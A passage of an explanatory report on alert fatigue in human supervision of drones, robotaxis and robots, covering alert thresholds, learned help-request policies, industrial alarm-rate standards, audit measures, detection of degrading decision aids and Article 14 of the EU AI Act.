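With these numbers, the software should log the event when the probability is below about 1.4%, alert the supervisor when it is between 1.4% and 28%, and land the drone when it is above 28%. If the supervisor has so little time that they would respond correctly to only 20% of alerts, alerting is hardly ever the best option, and the drone should land by itself above about 5%.

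*ALARMS* (2012) describes a planning system for aircraft that makes a similar trade-off. The system gives more credit when the pilot handles a hazard than when the automation handles it alone. Pilots usually take longer, so the system has to account for the time left before a deadline. Its estimates of how long pilots take vary with the phase of flight.

Some actions cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, so the automation can take them while it alerts the operator. A drone could hover, or a robotaxi could slow down, until someone responds. Uber's test car neither braked nor alerted anyone during its one-second pause.

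The rule depends on a realistic value of q. Engineers can estimate q by checking how often events with a given score turned out to be real, but test data usually contain a higher share of hazards than normal operation does. Suppose half of the test recordings contain a hazard, and a certain score is equally common in recordings with and without one. In the test, that score indicates a 50% chance of a hazard. If only 1 check in 100 involves a hazard in normal operation, the same score indicates a 1% chance. In the battery example, this difference would change the decision from acting alone to silent logging.

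Engineers also need to convert error rates into alerts per hour. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tests a system that listens for hazards a car's cameras cannot see. Its designers set a limit on false alarms and chose the threshold using recordings separate from those in the test. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% per time window led to 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. Even the 1% limit would mean an interruption about once a minute. These hourly rates are rough because the hazard-free recordings totaled only about six minutes, so the rate of 58 an hour is based on six alarms.

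### Software that learns when to ask

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained software to decide when a robot should alert its supervisor. They treated the decision as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. The main hidden fact was whether the supervisor's help would be useful.

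The software used the robot's recent movement, the newly explored area, a map of nearby obstacles and the time since the last alert. During training on 134 simulated missions, it gained points for progress and for alerts that led to useful help. It lost points for alerts that brought no help if the robot then made progress without it.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then each supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors in three 10-minute sessions while checking photographs of objects it had detected. In one session, the robot gave no alerts. In another, it sent alerts according to fixed rules, such as when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third, it used the learned policy.

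| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Multiplying the averages suggests that the learned policy mainly removed unsuccessful alerts, which fell from about 9 to 4 per session, while successful ones fell from about 8 to 7. Participants did not trust the robot significantly more or find its alerts more useful, so their ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

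A simpler rule might achieve much of this. In simulations, Jiang and colleagues also tried a rule under which the robot requested help only when it was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to be useful. This achieved more than half of the learned policy's gain in explored area over the fixed rules. Engineers can also inspect the rule more easily than a neural network. The researchers did not test the rule with real people, and ten-minute sessions cannot show whether either approach prevents alert fatigue over months.

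The learned policy also did not track how tired, busy or trusting the supervisor was. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) modelled the supervisor's trust as the hidden state of a POMDP. A simulated robot collected objects from shelves, either alone or by asking the supervisor to operate its arm. The human-robot team gained 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, gained 1 if it asked for help and gained none if the supervisor interrupted.

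If the supervisor never interrupts, the robot scores higher on average on that attempt by asking for help whenever its chance of success is below 71%. If a distrustful supervisor interrupts 30% of the time, that threshold rises to 78%. The researchers estimated how trust changed from one experiment and tested the resulting policy in another, where it outperformed a policy that ignored trust. Their estimates also suggest that asking for help with difficult objects can increase trust, so a request need not reduce compliance if the supervisor can see why the robot made it.

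A drone version is at an earlier stage and has been tested only with a simulated supervisor. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) simulated a person supervising four delivery drones with 32 readings on the screen. The software estimated which readings the supervisor had looked at and highlighted important changes that the supervisor probably did not know about. Each highlight carried a penalty to discourage overuse, but a high penalty can also stop the software from highlighting real problems. The software often highlighted critical events such as a failed rotor, but it missed some.

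### Limits from the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have long used limits on the number of alarms per operator. The best known come from EEMUA 191, a guide by a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. ISA-18.2 gives these averages for one operator in normal operation:

| Period | Very likely to be acceptable | Maximum manageable |
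|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 1 alarm | About 2 alarms |
| 1 hour | About 6 | About 12 |
| 1 day | About 150 | About 300 |

The standard also counts more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a flood, which should happen less than 1% of the time. EEMUA 191 rates an average of less than one alarm per 10 minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. For the 10 minutes after a major disturbance, it rates up to 10 alarms as manageable and more than 100 as definitely excessive. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting the EEMUA recommendations can mean cutting alarms tenfold.

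The limits rest mainly on industry experience and on how long plant operators need to notice an alarm, find its cause and correct it. They are not experimentally established thresholds for alert fatigue. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which sounded 300 to 400 times a day. That is only slightly above the maximum manageable rate, so keeping alarms just below that maximum would not guarantee that operators pay attention.

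A fleet operator would have to adapt the limits because they apply per person. For someone supervising twenty drones, a maximum of 12 alarms an hour allows 0.6 per drone. Even at Sezgin's lowest false-alarm rate, 4.09 an hour per drone, twenty drones would produce about 82 false alarms an hour, almost seven times the maximum.

Handling times also differ. Twelve alerts an hour would take up 17% of a supervisor's time if each took 51 seconds to handle, the average length of a stop in the Coventry experiment, but only 5% if each took 15 seconds. A remote assistant who only answers short requests can probably handle more of them than a plant operator who also has a process to run. Limits on utilisation and waiting times would suit the assistant's job better than a limit on the number of requests.

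An hourly limit is also a poor guide to urgent alerts. A plant operator may have minutes to respond to an alarm, while a driver may have two seconds to avoid a pedestrian. A car should not withhold a collision warning because the driver has already had two in the last ten minutes. When alerts exceed the limit, engineers should look for some to remove or combine, or assign fewer vehicles to each person.

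### Checking the alerts

A control room needs a record of what happened before and after each alert. The log should include the evidence, the threshold in use, what the operator saw, when they opened the alert, what they did and whether the hazard was real. It should also record events that the software handled alone or logged silently. Managers can then track several measures:

| Measure | Possible problem |
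|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are true, by type | The threshold is too low or a sensor is faulty |
| Response rate to alerts that needed action | Operators distrust the alerts or are too busy |
| Share of alerts that nobody investigates | The workload is too high |
| Response time of the slowest 5% | Operators are putting alerts off |
| Utilisation | Each person has too many vehicles |
| Hazards found without an alert | The threshold is too high or the detector is failing |

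*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue in computer security partly by the share of alerts on which analysts make no decision. Each site sets how large a share it will tolerate. The share is easy to calculate, but managers also need to look at utilisation to tell whether analysts are overloaded or distrust the alerts. Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) warns that companies often blame operators for failures caused by alarm system design.

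Alerts that lead to no action are candidates for removal, but managers first need to find out why nobody acted. If the operator was already dealing with the problem, a way to acknowledge the alert would be enough. If the alert needed action and the operator ignored it, removing it would hide the failure. If it never needed action, the software can log it silently.

Even if none of 300 alerts of one type needed action, the true share that need action could still plausibly be as high as 1%. That would be low enough to justify silent logging in the battery example, but it might not be for a hazard that could kill someone.

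Before changing a threshold, engineers should estimate the alert load at a realistic rate of faults. They can measure the hit rate on staged faults and the false-alarm rate on long recordings of ordinary operation, then combine these with the actual frequency of faults. Testing people is harder, because a realistic simulator session may contain no real hazards. One solution is to test many supervisors in long sessions, each with mostly false alerts and one or two true ones. About 100 people would then provide the 150 responses needed for each setting. If the simulations go well, a company could introduce the new setting at randomly chosen desks and compare them with the rest.

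A quieter system also needs a way to find the hazards it misses. In the earlier example, the strict setting misses two hazards among 989 silent checks. A reviewer sampling these checks at random would need to look at about 770 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Running the sensitive setting silently in the background is much more efficient. It would log about 98 events that the strict setting does not flag, including an average of 1.9 of the two missed hazards. A colleague could review these events later without interrupting the supervisor.

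### Why operators may not notice a failing detector

A detector can get worse after its threshold has been set, for example if a sensor wears out or conditions change. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how well people notice such a decline. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially right 75% or 90% of the time. After learning how reliable it was, they did 100 more inspections, in which its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. They checked each of the aid's judgements and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable overall.

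The researchers estimated how large a drop would be needed for half of such tests to lead to a report:

| Inspections completed | Drop needed, 75% aid | Drop needed, 90% aid |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The figures for 20 inspections are extrapolations, because no aid became more than 10 points less reliable. After 80 and 100 inspections, people needed a clearly larger drop before they reported a failure in the aid that had started more reliable. But they were also more willing to report failures in the 75% aid when its reliability had not changed. Under the study's fitted model, a typical participant had a 31% chance of wrongly reporting a decline in that aid by the end, compared with 9% for the 90% aid.

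Small declines in an aid's accuracy are hard to detect because errors vary by chance. An aid that is right 90% of the time averages 10 errors in 100 inspections, but it will make 15 or more about 7% of the time. If its accuracy falls to 85%, it will average 15 errors. According to the model, a typical participant has a 55% chance of reporting this decline within 100 inspections. The chance is 16% for someone one standard deviation less inclined to report failures.

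Unlike a drone supervisor, participants knew that a decline was possible, checked every judgement and saw both misses and false alarms. A supervisor may never discover a miss. If the sensitive battery monitor's hit rate fell from 99% to 80% while its false alarms stayed the same, the number of alerts would fall only from 109 to 107 per 1,000 checks. A supervisor might not notice this drop, or might think it meant the system had improved.

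Tan and colleagues recommend displays that show trends and past performance, so that people can connect scattered errors. Engineers can also test the detector by replaying the same recorded faults after every software update. Because the recordings don't change, any drop in detections comes from the software. Worn sensors need separate checks, such as comparing a battery monitor's readings with the battery's condition at its next inspection.

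### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes safety components of many products. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

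- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

The article does not limit the number of alerts or specify what share must be true. It explicitly warns about over-reliance but not about alert fatigue. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. The same objection applies to alert fatigue. Telling a supervisor about the cry-wolf effect does not remove 99 false alerts, and the inspection experiment suggests that people asked to watch for anomalies will not reliably notice a gradual decline.

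In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as certain critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

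Article 14 will not apply directly to most automated cars and drones even then. EU laws on motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft are listed in Section B of Annex I, and the few parts of the Act that apply to products under those laws do not include Article 14 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes certain new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. Those rules could eventually set similar duties for carmakers and drone manufacturers.

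Software in a fleet's control centre might also fall under Article 14 through Annex III, which includes AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. This description fits a city's traffic-control system more clearly than a robotaxi company's system for sending questions to remote assistants, so a fleet operator would need to establish whether its own software counts.
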